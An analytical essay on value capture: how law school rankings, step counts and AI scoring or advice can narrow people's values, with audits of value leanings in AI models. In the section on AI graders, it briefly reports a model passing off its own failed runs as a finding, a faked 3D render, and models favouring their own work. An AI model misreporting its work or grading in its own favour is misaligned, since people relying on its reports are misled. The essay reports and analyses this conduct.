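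A defender of the rankings could reply that an access school doesn't help students who borrow heavily and then fail the bar exam. That risk justifies looking closely at each applicant's chances, and perhaps rejecting some, but it doesn't justify rejecting applicants just because they fall below the median.

Schools also found ways to improve the numbers without changing anything else. Dale Whitman, as president of the Association of American Law Schools, listed several in 2002. Schools encouraged weak candidates to apply so they could reject them and appear more selective. They kept the first-year class small and filled the later years with transfers from other schools. They also gave unemployed graduates temporary jobs when U.S. News counted who was working. These tricks are weak evidence that schools' values changed, since a school can use them without changing its goals.

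### Deans who complied without agreeing

Nguyen uses this case to illustrate value capture, but many of the deans in it did not accept the simplified value. In 2003, 178 of the 186 deans of accredited schools signed the Council's letter against the rankings. Signing a letter is easy, and a dean whose school ranks badly has an obvious motive to sign. But most of the administrators interviewed also thought the rankings did more harm than good. Several could describe in detail what was special about their school and were frustrated that outsiders cared only about its rank.

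Deans complied because other people used the rankings. One dean said it would be "stupid in a competitive environment" to ignore measures that could make the school lose its best students. This dean wanted a better rank as a means of getting better students and giving them more opportunities, goals that a dean might also have had in 1985. Espeland describes deans as anxious because they believed they knew what was best for their school but felt unable to do it. If their values had fully changed, they would have had no reason to feel torn.

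Some deans approved of the rankings, which isn't evidence of a captured value either. One, a self-described outlier, said that before the rankings a dean "could pontificate about how great his program was", whereas now anyone could check. The same dean thought the basic goals had stayed the same, "but now we have metrics". U.S. News made a similar argument in 1990, when it complained that buyers could compare compact-disc players more easily than professional schools. An applicant with no lawyers in the family probably gained more from a public list than one whose parents already knew which schools were good.

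A school's priorities can change even if its dean's do not. An institution can give weight to something only through its decisions, so a school that awards most of its scholarships by test score is giving weight to test scores. The dean's regret does not help an applicant who loses a scholarship. The case supports the finding that many law schools changed their priorities, and also the finding that many of the people running them kept their old values and disliked the result.

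That gap might close as the staff change. Associate deans and the admissions and careers offices faced the most pressure. Sauder recalls that some of these staff knew colleagues who had lost their jobs over poor numbers. He also recalls that people who were good at managing numbers were taking over these posts. Careers offices, which had mostly counselled students, focused on maximizing the employment rate. Universities also began asking candidates for dean what they planned to do about the rankings. The water agencies may have changed in a similar way when they hired economists.

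In the 2021 interview, Sauder suggests that deans who have never known a law school without rankings may also question them less, though he calls this an empirical question. Espeland agrees that there may be less anguish than before, but suspects that most people still think the measures are poor and resent the time they take. The original interviews can't settle this, because so many of the people interviewed remembered law schools before rankings, and their scepticism may have depended on that memory.

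### Business schools and competing rankings

Business schools had rankings too, but from several publishers. Business Week began ranking them in 1988, and U.S. News, the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal also published lists. Sauder and Espeland interviewed 30 business school administrators to find out whether having several rankings made a difference.

Having several rankings did not remove the pressure on business schools, which also moved money towards whatever the rankings counted, gamed the figures and lost some of their independence. But their deans said that small changes in rank did less damage because the lists disagreed. A school that fell from 12th to 16th on one list might have risen on another, and could advertise the better result. The disagreement also made outsiders somewhat more sceptical, since someone who sees the same school at 9th and 17th in the same year has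 reason to doubt that either number is exact.

Having several rankings therefore seems to give a school more freedom to decide what it wants to be known for. The comparison is only suggestive, because it rests on 30 interviews and law and business schools differ in other ways. U.S. News ranked every accredited law school, but only the top 25 or 50 schools in other professional fields. A business school with modest ambitions could stay off the list, while a law school with a mission to widen access appeared in the bottom tier every year. This difference, rather than the number of rankings, may explain some of the relief that business deans described.

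### The withdrawals from U.S. News

Deans had tried for years to resist the rankings, with little success. Espeland attributes this to the deans' lack of control over applicants, the people who mattered most. As long as applicants kept reading the list, a school that ignored it lost students to schools that didn't.

In November 2022 Yale Law School, which U.S. News had long ranked first, announced that it would stop taking part in the rankings. Tipping the Scales' *U.S. News Takes Aim at Top Law Schools Amidst Rankings Boycott* reports that Harvard and several University of California law schools soon followed. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, called the rankings "profoundly flawed" and wrote that they discouraged schools from supporting public interest careers, giving need-based aid and welcoming working-class students. 2Civility's *U.S. News & World Report Amends Law School Rankings Amid Boycott*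 reports that more than 20 schools had by then said they would no longer supply data.

These statements are evidence about whether the schools' values had changed. After more than thirty years of annual rankings, deans could still name the goals the formula left out, and they gave those goals as their reasons for leaving. Some schools had also kept pursuing them at their own expense. Georgetown University said that its law school had placed more graduates in public service over the previous decade than any other top school, partly by paying for fellowships itself. Until then, U.S. News had given such school-funded jobs less credit than other jobs.

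But the schools' public statements flatter them. Most of the schools that left were famous and could expect strong applicants however U.S. News ranked them. An access school in the bottom tier had more reason to object but could less easily leave. The schools that left may also have had other motives. Accepted, an admissions consultancy, suggested that they expected the Supreme Court to ban race-conscious admissions and wanted to be free to rely less on test scores. This is only the consultancy's interpretation, though the Court did rule that way in June 2023.

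U.S. News also continued to rank every accredited school, including those that had withdrawn, so applicants could still see those schools' ranks in the next edition. As Spivey Consulting's *Answering U.S. News Law School Rankings Withdrawal Questions from 11/16/2022* (2022) explained, most of the data were public or came from the magazine's own surveys. U.S. News would need a substitute for spending per student, the main exception, which then made up 10% of the score.

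The withdrawals led U.S. News to change its formula. Blueprint Prep's *What Does It Mean for the Top Law Schools to Leave* lists two early changes: U.S. News stopped penalising jobs that schools funded themselves, and it counted graduates in further study as fully as those with jobs. It also gave less weight to reputation and to new students' test scores and grades, and more to employment and bar exam results. These changes met some of the deans' complaints about public service. But they replaced one set of weights with another, and schools moved up and down more in the new rankings than in the old ones, so chance plays a larger part in which schools gain applicants.

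The deans' announcements don't show whether admissions priorities recovered. It would help to compare each school's scholarship spending by need and by test score, and the range of scores among its admitted students, before and after 2022. If schools had valued test scores only as a means to a better rank, they should have cared less about them as the scores' weight in the rankings fell. If schools kept paying to attract high scorers, the staff might have come to value the scores themselves, or they might still be competing for applicants who value them.

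Even a clear change would be difficult to interpret. Schools that stayed in the rankings are a weak comparison group, because the formula changed for them too. The Supreme Court's ruling also gave every school a new reason to rethink how it used test scores. Money that a school stops spending on high scorers would not necessarily go to poor students. Spivey Consulting (2022) expected that some of it would, but thought that schools might cut their spending on aid if they no longer had a ranking to improve.

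## The theory of value capture and its critics

In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) takes his clearest example from law school applicants, many of whom stopped asking what they wanted from a legal education and aimed for the highest-ranked school that would admit them. The deans who resented the rankings but still tried to improve their school's rank are a less clear case, since Nguyen grants that they may only have been responding to bad incentives. His theory is about how a change like the applicants' happens and what people lose by it.

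### How a simple value takes over

In value capture, as Nguyen defines it, a person or group starts with values that are rich and subtle, or is still working out what to value. They then encounter an explicit version of one of those values in their surroundings, often in an institution. This version is usually simplified and often a number. It comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life, and they use it without adapting it.

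Suppose Ruth, a retired bus driver, wants to be healthier. By that she means climbing the stairs without stopping, sleeping through the night and losing the stiffness from thirty years of driving. She couldn't fully define health, and she is still finding out what helps. On Tuesdays she swims with her sister. Her daughter gives her a watch that counts steps, with a target of 10,000 a day. Walking for an hour adds about 6,000 steps, while swimming for an hour adds almost none. By spring, when her sister asks how her health is, Ruth answers with last week's average step count. She has given up swimming and walks on a sore knee to reach her daily target.

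Ruth never decided that steps mattered more than her sister, and Nguyen suspects that people seldom make such a decision. He describes a couple who, on a long European holiday with one of his relatives, wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily goal. In his view, they put the step count first because it was so clear, and no device measured friendship or art.

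A number is easier to reason with than a rich value. At nine in the evening Ruth knows exactly how many steps she still needs, but she can't easily tell whether she is less stiff than she was in March. Nguyen compares the relief of this clarity to the pleasure of games, where players know what to aim for and how well they have done. He also draws on psychologists' finding that people more readily believe claims that are easier to take in, even when the only difference is a more legible font. Numbers are familiar to everyone, so he infers that people trust them more than they should. The inference is reasonable, but the font experiments didn't test whether people trust numbers too much.

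A number is also easier to justify to other people. Ruth's doctor and neighbours understand "10,000 steps" at once, while "less stiff" takes some explaining. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry on the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee behind it warned in a long report that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and competed over their rank, although it brought no concrete reward. They may have wanted the prestige, but incentives explain their behaviour less easily than that of the deans, who stood to lose students and money.

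The change may not show in what people say they value. Ruth may still say that health is about feeling well, but judge whether a particular day was healthy by the count. Nguyen calls this application capture, and suspects that it is just as common as cases in which people change how they describe their values. A survey of what Ruth says she cares about would miss it.

### Proxies under reflective control

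Nobody can think through everything they value before each decision, so people need rules of thumb. Nguyen therefore doesn't count using a proxy as value capture when the person keeps it under "full reflective control". For example, after three months Ruth might ask herself whether the stairs are easier and whether she sleeps better. If so, she keeps the target, but if her knee is worse, she swaps two of her walks for swims. She has the same watch as before and does the same things on most days, but she uses her fuller idea of health to decide whether to keep the target.

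Without this exclusion, every household budget would count as value capture. But the exclusion also makes capture hard to observe, because a person who controls a proxy and a person controlled by one can behave identically for months. Their behavior differs only when the proxy conflicts with the richer value. An observer would have to ask when Ruth last changed or ignored her target, and why. People can also lose control of a proxy without deciding to. Nguyen has heard many people say that they put on a Fitbit, a wearable step counter, for health or happiness, and found years later that they had forgotten the larger goal.

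### What people lose

Nguyen's published argument explains the harm of value capture in terms of fit. He first tried to explain it as a loss of autonomy, but gave up that version after reading feminist philosophers on how much even an independent person's values owe to other people. He remains undecided about the autonomy argument.

Nguyen's argument starts from the philosopher Elijah Millgram's claim that people can't deduce what to care about from a general idea of the good life. They have to try goals out and learn from their boredom or absorption which ones suit them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to work his way up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He came home happy once he began looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them with as much control as he could. If people live better when they adjust their values in this way, someone who adopts a ready-made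 value and never adjusts it will probably end up with values that suit them less well.

Nguyen argues that a better metric wouldn't solve the problem, because institutions need metrics that ignore local differences. He takes an example from Porter's history of quantification. The English once measured land in hides, and a hide was as much land as an average family needed to live on. It was smaller on fertile soil than on poor soil, so only people who knew the place could say how big it was. Distant officials preferred the acre, which anyone can measure and add up but which doesn't show how many people the land can feed. Step counts are like acres in this respect. If a million people adopt the same step target unchanged, their ideas of health also become more alike, so value capture can make people's values converge as well as make them coarser.

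Value capture also keeps people's values from developing. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, a paper on the cultural assumptions behind AI, takes Nguyen to mean that a metric can represent a value correctly today and still stop it from developing. Ruth, for example, might have discovered that what she liked best about swimming was the cold water, and organised her winters around it.

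The argument from fit rests mostly on Millgram's philosophy and on Nguyen's own experience. Nguyen predicts that captured values will usually serve people worse, but offers no measurements of how people with captured values fare. If Ruth were happier and healthier with the watch than without it, the argument would give her no reason to take it off.

### What *The Score* adds

In *The Score*, published in January 2026, Nguyen keeps the definition almost unchanged but applies it much more widely. He said in Prospect's *C Thi Nguyen* (2026) that he had set out to explain the past twenty years of algorithms and gamification (adding points and levels to ordinary activities), but came to see them as the latest step in a 400-year expansion of bureaucratic record-keeping. On this view, Ruth's watch and the Army Corps of Engineers' benefit-cost ratio belong to the same history. In the book, he also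 uses the term "the gap" for the difference between what is important and what bureaucracies can easily track.

One example of value capture is Nguyen himself. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he recalls going into philosophy because he loved questions about the meaning of life. In graduate school he learned to care about journal and department rankings, and he ended up writing technical papers that bored him.

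Much of the book is about why scores are enjoyable in games and dispiriting at work. brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2026) quotes a passage on fly-fishing, in which catching fish is "the goal—but not the purpose". The goal gives anglers something to look for, and they start to notice when the mayflies hatch. Nguyen had argued in an earlier paper, *Games Unlike Life* (2023), that a game sets the player's goal but leaves the player free to decide why to play, and whether to play again. 99% Invisible's *The Score*, an account of the book, points out that scoring systems outside games are much harder to leave. Someone who dislikes a board game can put it away, but an employee who ignores performance targets may be fired.

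This adds to the idea of reflective control, which in the 2024 paper seems to depend mainly on whether a person stops to think. But an employee may think hard, conclude that a target is harmful and still have to meet it. Nguyen advises such people to keep an ironic distance, and to change the scoring where they have the power to. He lets the students in one of his classes design their grading system.

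The book is also less critical of metrics. In *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything*, an interview with Mounk, Nguyen says he used to think metrics were wholly bad. He now argues that their benefits and drawbacks have the same cause, since a number is useful to strangers only because someone has removed its context. Body mass index, a ratio of weight to height, is a terrible way for one person to define health, but it works well as an alarm for public health officials. If a whole country's average jumps by five points, they should investigate.

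### How value capture differs from Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a small model of how this happens. Suppose that only two things matter, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and that resources are limited:

true value = x + y, where 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of happiness or beauty takes twice as many resources as the unit before. The best result a planner can achieve with the available resources is about 3.3 units of each, for a total value of 6.6. But beauty is hard to measure, so the planner maximises happiness alone and ends up with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. True value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the planner started with three units of each, but rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if the planner started with two of each. Aiming at a proxy therefore does damage only under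 some conditions, and Neth's paper is about what those conditions are.

In this model, what matters is x + y throughout, so the planner can regret the bad result. Value capture would change the formula itself, so that the planner cared only about x. By that standard, the move from 3 to 4.25 is pure progress, and the planner has nothing to regret. An unsigned essay, *Is "Value Capture" a Convincing Objection to Gamification?*, reports that Nguyen's 2020 book *Games: Agency as Art* calls value capture more insidious than Goodhart's law.

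Goodhart failures and value capture can each happen without the other. The temporary jobs that law schools gave to unemployed graduates were a Goodhart failure without value capture. Ruth's case would be value capture without a Goodhart failure if her step count still predicted her health quite accurately and she would keep chasing it even if it didn't.

Schmer-Galunder conflates value capture with Goodhart failures, describing the pursuit of flawed proxies by AI systems as value capture "at machine speed and civilizational scale". But a system that exploits a flawed proxy may leave people's own values unchanged. The distinction matters for repairing the damage, because asking people what they really wanted helps after a Goodhart failure, but after value capture they may sincerely answer with the metric.

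### Moral deskilling

People's moral judgment could also deteriorate even if they don't adopt a simpler value. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that moral judgment is a skill people maintain by using it. When a machine makes their decisions, they get less practice at noticing what matters in a situation and deciding what to do about it, so they become worse at both. Vallor calls this moral deskilling.

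On the hospital committee, a deskilled nurse would still believe that a doctor's promise to a patient matters but would no longer know how to weigh it against another patient's need for the bed, while a nurse whose values had been captured would think the promise irrelevant. Both might have nothing to say at the first meeting after the hospital switched off the AI system, so their silence wouldn't prove that their values had changed. After some months of hard cases, the deskilled nurse should begin to recover. Deskilling could also make capture more likely, because a ready-made value is more tempting to someone who has lost confidence in their own judgment.

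The analogy with other skills has a weak point. A pilot who lands badly finds out at once, but an ethics committee may never learn that it decided a case badly. Without that feedback, practice could entrench the committee's prejudices as easily as improve its judgment. If it did entrench them, people would lose less by handing decisions over to AI.

Very little research has tested Vallor's claim directly. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, gathered 937 papers, of which 584 were empirical. Only 21 of those were specifically about AI. They found mainly conceptual work and narrative reviews on moral deskilling, plus a few systematic reviews. They cite one quasi-experimental classroom study that reported a modest effect consistent with AI displacing reflective work and contact with other people.

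The claim that relying on AI weakens moral judgment is plausible but, for now, largely untested. The review set out to collect harms, so a lack of interest in finding them doesn't explain the shortage of evidence. It leaves out recent work because its searches ended in August 2025. Žnidarič and colleagues also note that research on AI and cognition relies overwhelmingly on self-reports, which are poorly suited to studying this harm because people whose moral judgment has weakened may not be able to tell.

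### Do all values come from outside?

An obvious objection to the theory is that everyone gets their values from outside themselves. Children learn them from parents, and adults keep learning them from colleagues, friends and religions. Nguyen agrees, and calls it naive to think that values spring from "some magical inner place". He is concerned with what people do with a value after they acquire it. A friend taught him to love jazz by explaining what thrilled her about live improvisation. He thinks she would have been disappointed if he had loved exactly the same things about it ten years later. He developed the value she gave him into something of his own. Ruth can't adapt her watch's step count in this way. Even if a swim loosens her back, she can't make the watch count it as 5,000 steps. Nguyen compares such metrics to a software licence, which users must accept whole or not at all.

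This answers the objection, but it also widens the theory. A religious convert might keep the dietary laws exactly as written because obeying them unaltered is the point. The convert has then adopted an outside value without adapting it, which is close to Nguyen's short definition of capture. Nguyen could accept that result, since he says capture is sometimes worthwhile despite its drawbacks, but then calling something value capture doesn't by itself show that anything has gone wrong.

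In *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp raises a related worry about Nguyen's account of games. She thinks it relies on a picture of stable selves with lasting goals that his own discussion undermines. The same worry could apply to value capture. If people's goals are always shifting, Ruth's move from stiffness to steps might be just one more shift. In his reply to Camp, Nguyen embraces the idea that people are fluid, and lists goals he has tried himself, including neuroscience, a technology start-up and growing herbs for Korean cooking. On this picture, capture is bad because it stops people from moving on, so the theory doesn't need to assume that Ruth has betrayed an original self.

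### Simple values and acting together

Simple targets let large numbers of people cooperate, and Nguyen doesn't want to give that up. He thinks vaccination campaigns and cuts in carbon emissions are worth the loss of nuance. He also admits that groups can simplify their goals without anyone forcing them to. When the humanities departments at his university united against budget cuts, they settled on two targets: 5% more faculty posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen, who says he has slightly fictionalised the story, would also have liked to push for creative work and a wider range of intellectual interests. But the departments had no way to track those over the years as their representatives changed. Even the targets they wrote themselves were crude, because a large group can only pursue what all its members can recognise. Nguyen calls this value swamping.

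As a remedy, he proposes "value federalism", in which people would share standard values for some purposes and keep their own for the rest, much as countries set some laws nationally and leave others to towns. A common target makes sense for emissions, for example, but not for music or family life.

Value federalism has no clear rule for deciding which values belong at which level. According to the unsigned essay on gamification, Nguyen shows at most a loose connection between the scale of a problem and the usefulness of simple metrics. The hospital committee is a difficult case for him because its decision is both intimate and institutional. A dying man's family wants the committee to consider a promise that only they and the doctor know about, while patients waiting for a bed want it to treat like cases alike. Value federalism doesn't determine whose claim should take priority.

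### Can people endorse the change?

People often buy step counters because they want to be pushed to walk more. The unsigned essay argues that these buyers already reflected when they made the purchase, and that nothing is wrong if they adopt the metric willingly and check now and then that their reasons still hold. Nguyen and the essay disagree less than they seem to. He wouldn't call it capture if a buyer really does check and would change the target if necessary, because that buyer still controls the proxy. If the buyer never checks, Nguyen's answer is that adopting a metric willingly doesn't make it suit the buyer any better.

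Ridge (2021), in *The Value of Value Capture*, distinguishes inaccurate values from values that make a person's life go worse. The two usually coincide, but Ridge presents a harder case in which they don't. Suppose an occasional glass of wine would be ideal for someone with a history of binge drinking. The risk from any single drink is tiny, so each time the pleasure seems worth it. But if each drink carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to alcoholism, 700 drinks would carry a chance of about 50%. This person is better off believing that no drink is ever worth the risk, even though the belief is false, and an app that counts sober days may help sustain it.

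Reflection is part of the danger here, because each time people reconsider a single drink, they decide in favour of it. The same reasoning applies wherever small harms add up, as with cigarettes. So keeping every value open to review is not always the best policy. Nguyen doesn't discuss Ridge's paper, though he accepts that capture is a trade-off and sometimes a good one. Ridge grants that the details are empirical. Some evidence suggests that people who believe one drink will ruin them respond to a slip by assuming that all is lost and bingeing.

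People may also come to approve of a change after it has happened. Nguyen points out that someone who cares only about money can be wholehearted and full of energy. Like the hospital committee in its tenth year, such a person judges the change by the very values in question. But Nguyen does the same when he approves of his own switch to elegant climbs. To avoid this problem, he relies on feelings such as boredom and dread, which people can notice even when their scores are excellent. He realized how strongly philosophy's rankings influenced him because he was bored.

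Feelings are a much worse guide for people who enjoy being captured, and they can fail to reflect harm to others at all. The couple on holiday may have been delighted with their step counts, but Nguyen's relative missed out on their company at the opera.

### Rich values or vague ones?

A sceptic might say that values described as "rich and subtle" are merely unclear. Before she had the watch, Ruth could have told herself that she was getting healthier whatever she did. A value that rules nothing out gives no guidance and can excuse almost anything. *The Score* partly concedes this. In 99% Invisible's retelling, New York's police began counting arrests and closed cases, and the figures exposed corruption and bias before officers learned to manipulate them. Nguyen admits that he got the story from a television drama, so it works better as an illustration than as evidence.

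Nguyen could reasonably reply that a value can be hard to explain to strangers and still be definite to the person who holds it. One of his own rules is to exercise every day until he gets a "pleasant, warm, cheerful feeling". He can tell when he has the feeling, although no institution could write it into a policy. A hide of land was similarly definite to the people who farmed it. One way to tell a rich value from a vague one is to check whether its holder can recognise violations of it. The retired teacher on the hospital committee, who thinks that leaving a patient's curtain open is an offence against dignity, passes this test, but someone who would call any treatment dignified fails it.

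Many people's values probably lie in between, and the definition of capture also covers people who haven't worked out their values yet. Nguyen therefore can't assume that everyone who adopts a metric had something better before. For a 22-year-old law school applicant who has never thought about what the law is for, a school's rank may be the first definite goal. If Nguyen is right, the applicant loses the chance to develop a better one, and comparing the applicant's values before and after wouldn't reveal that loss.

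## How AI judgments resemble metrics and how they differ

Nguyen developed his theory for step counts and rankings, and an AI system's judgment may work differently. Ruth's watch counts only steps, but she could tell a chatbot about the swimming, her sister and her sore knee, and it might advise her to stop aiming for 10,000 steps and go back to the pool. The hospital's AI system is more like the watch, because it turns every patient's file into the same two estimates and a recommendation.

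### Scoring people and advising them

Some AI systems score people, for instance by ranking job applicants, marking essays or reviewing papers for a journal. Others advise people in conversation. The table compares both kinds of system with a law school's rank on six features that seem to have made metrics influential.

| Feature | Law school rank | AI score of a person | AI advice in conversation |
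|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | One number | Usually a number, or accept and reject | Paragraphs, often with a recommendation |
| One common form | One formula for about 190 schools | The same test for every applicant to a job | Varies with what the user says |
| Easy circulation | Anyone can quote it | Managers can compare and forward it | The recommendation travels, the reasons mostly don't |
| Apparent neutrality | High, though editors chose the weights | High, because a machine produces it | Mixed: users see reasons but not how the model weighs them |
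| Rewards attached | Students, donations, staff jobs | A job, a grade or a publication | Usually none |
| Few suppliers | One dominant magazine | The employer chooses, the applicant can't | Several, which may lean the same way |

AI scoring resembles a ranking in almost every row. Advice resembles a ranking much less, and the biggest difference is probably that no reward is attached to following advice. A law school that ignored its rank lost students, but Ruth loses nothing by ignoring a chatbot's advice.

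Advice has more influence when people use it to justify their decisions to others. The hospital committee can't easily repeat a two-hour discussion to an angry family, but it can say that it followed the system's recommendation. Porter found that agencies turned to calculation when outsiders distrusted their judgment. An AI recommendation could protect a committee in the same way, even if no member could explain how the system reached it.

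### How people present themselves to an AI

Applicants describe themselves differently when they think an AI is assessing them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, most recruited online. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college and learned that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. On seven-point scales, those who expected the AI said they would be more analytical than those who expected a person (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82).

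Another study included a group who described themselves without expecting to be assessed. Their average score for analytical thinking was 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for people who expected an AI. The increase over the first group was more than twice as large for those expecting an AI. If an employer had accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of the participants would have got the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment. People who expected an AI also played down their creativity and their attention to ethical and social considerations, although the researchers had not set out to test this.

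The effect also appeared when something was at stake. To get into a research pool, 1,789 people ranked four analytical and four intuitive qualities by how well each described them. The ranks of the analytical qualities add up to 18 if a person favours neither kind. The median total was 18 for people who expected a human assessor and 16 for those who expected an algorithm, which is like moving one analytical quality up two places. Some employers say that an AI screens applicants and a human makes the final decision. In a later study, that arrangement reduced the effect without removing it.

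Goergen and colleagues trace the effect to a belief that AI rates people mainly on analytical ability. They tested this by asking some participants to write about why they might be wrong about what the algorithm was good at. These participants then ranked their qualities much as people assessed by a human did. Another group wrote about why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, and then presented themselves as less analytical than people assessed by a human did.

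The applicants showed reactivity even though they had no published formula to react to. Law school deans knew what U.S. News counted, but these applicants had to guess what the AI would favour and may have guessed wrongly. A short writing exercise removed the effect, which suggests that they had changed how they presented themselves and not their values. An organisation's values could still change through the people it selects. A hospital that recruited nurses this way might end up with more who were willing to call themselves analytical.

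Harvard Business Review's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025) says that candidates present a "potentially more homogeneous" version of themselves. "Potentially" is right because the main results compare averages, which can't show that candidates became more alike.

### AI as a grader of work

An AI grader may also reward the wrong work. Epoch AI, a research group, gives AI models tasks from its staff's jobs, such as designing a chart or planning an experiment, and the staff mark the results against the standard they expect of a colleague. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met that standard, and that models preferred their own output to better human work.

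*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes mistakes from an earlier round of the same project that a grader would need to notice. Claude Fable 5.1 crammed a graph with information where Epoch's designer had drawn a clean, simple one. In an experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

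An AI grader might favour its own work because the style is familiar or because it misses the faults. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* supports the second explanation with the case of a faked 3D render. Catching the fake meant opening the project and inspecting its geometry, which a judge that can't reliably use the software won't do. However, Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce the bias towards a model's own work, and could increase it. If missed faults explained the bias, more capable models should be fairer judges.

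Epoch's tasks come from one organisation, so its result may not apply to school essays or job applications. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI found that its automated grader agreed with human experts only about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. Still, a student who learns that the grader gives AI-written prose higher marks has a reason to imitate that prose. If thousands of students do so, their essays will become more alike, even if none of them comes to admire that kind of writing.

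### Auditing the values in AI advice

A chatbot's advice comes with no score to inspect, so researchers present models with dilemmas and look for a pattern in their choices. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, one each for careers, friendship, questions to men, and questions to women. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town.

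GPT-4o labelled each option with the main value behind it, in this case fulfilment for the city and stability for the town. Two of the researchers checked 800 of these labels and accepted 92%. They then grouped 2,288 different values under four headings: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection. Three models from different companies (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash) read each dilemma and picked an option without explaining why.

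The study scored each value by how often it won against the other three:

winning rate of growth = (rate against security + rate against achievement + rate against connection) / 3

If a model chose growth in 55% of its conflicts with security, 50% with achievement and 60% with connection, growth would have a winning rate of 55%. A rate of 50% would mean that, on average, the model chose growth as often as it chose the competing value.

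Connection had the lowest winning rate in all three models. Growth beat both connection and security overall, but its lead over achievement was not statistically significant. The models responded to context, giving security more weight and growth less on the women's forum than on the careers forum. Growth still beat connection on every forum, and the difference was statistically significant in every case except DeepSeek's on the men's forum, which supplied only 389 of the dilemmas.

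The main weakness of this evidence is that it lacks a human comparison. People who ask strangers whether to end a friendship may have good reason to end it, and a sensible person might choose growth as often as the model does. Each option can also serve several values, since someone may move to a city to be near a sister. Finally, a forced choice leaves out most of what a chatbot would normally say. In conversation, a model that picks the city might spend half its answer on how to keep up with friends at home.

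### Do models from different companies agree?

Business schools had more freedom than law schools, partly because their rankings differed from one another. Users of AI advice would have similar freedom if switching chatbots gave them a truly different view of what matters.

The broadest recent audit, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), queried 106 models 150,000 times each and compared them with about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. The researchers converted both sets of answers into positions on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as tradition, security and self-direction, and measured the distances between them. Leading commercial models were on average 0.98 from the human mean, compared with a typical distance of 0.53 between humans. Repeated answers from a single model also varied little. For 11 of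 the 21 models examined closely, they varied less than the answers within any country. Someone who asks ten neighbours for advice will therefore probably hear a wider range of values than someone who asks one model ten times.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that capable models cluster tightly around a type of person who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction, and who makes up about a tenth of survey respondents. But their figures show less agreement between companies than that suggests. Of the twelve commercial models they list, nine are closest to this type, but six of those nine come from OpenAI. The other three, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, are closest to a more conventional type that respects authority. Gemini is almost three times as far from the human mean as Doubao. Values also differ between versions from the same company,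 so the values of a user's AI adviser may change suddenly without the user switching to another one.

Training could give models a common tendency even if their makers have different aims. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) found that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 gave much less varied answers than real Americans when simulating their views on abortion and immigration. It offers a mathematical explanation. Suppose that a share p of people hold one view and the rest hold another, and that a model gives the first view with probability q. Its chance of matching a person whose view it doesn't know is

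q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

If training rewards a model for matching the view of an unknown person, the model does best by always giving the majority view. Suppose 60% of people hold one view and 40% hold another. A model that gave each view in those proportions would match 52% of the time, while one that always gave the majority view would match 60% of the time. The minority view would disappear from that model's answers even though 40% of people hold it. A chatbot that knows something about its user can do better by giving the view most common among similar people, so different groups might hear different majority views.

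A wider range of models would not necessarily give better advice. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) put World Values Survey questions to five older models. The models furthest from the values of rich Western countries gave more culturally varied answers, but were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights principles. Some answers agreed that a man who can't father children is not a real man. Competing suppliers help a user who can compare their advice and reject the worst of it, but an isolated user might find a chatbot that confirms a prejudice.

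None of these audits observed a user. A model's lean towards growth matters little if people notice and discount it, or only ask about decisions they have already made. It could matter a lot to someone who asks every evening and no longer talks to friends. Finding out which case is more common requires experiments on users. Even a model with no detectable lean could make people worse at such decisions if they stopped thinking them through themselves.

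### What a conversation can do that a score cannot

Nguyen's theory depends on metrics leaving out context, as the acre leaves out the quality of the soil. An AI system can take in the details of a million fields, or the circumstances of a million people, and answer each one separately. If that works, institutions may no longer have to choose between a standard they can apply everywhere and a judgment that fits the particular case. AI advice could also reverse some of the narrowing that metrics have caused. For example, a chatbot could ask an applicant who wants the highest-ranked law school what kind of law they hope to practise, or tell the hospital committee that it has not discussed a doctor's promise.

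AI judgments could also help people put their values into words. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with an AI companion for a month, averaging about 159 messages each. In a two-hour interview, they then judged how well an AI could pick out their values from the chats, answer questions as they would, and explain its reasoning. By the end, 13 were convinced that AI can understand human values. Participants praised the system as a "third-person mirror" that drew new connections between parts of their lives. They objected when it made too much of a passing remark, missed a cultural nuance, or treated them as a stereotype.

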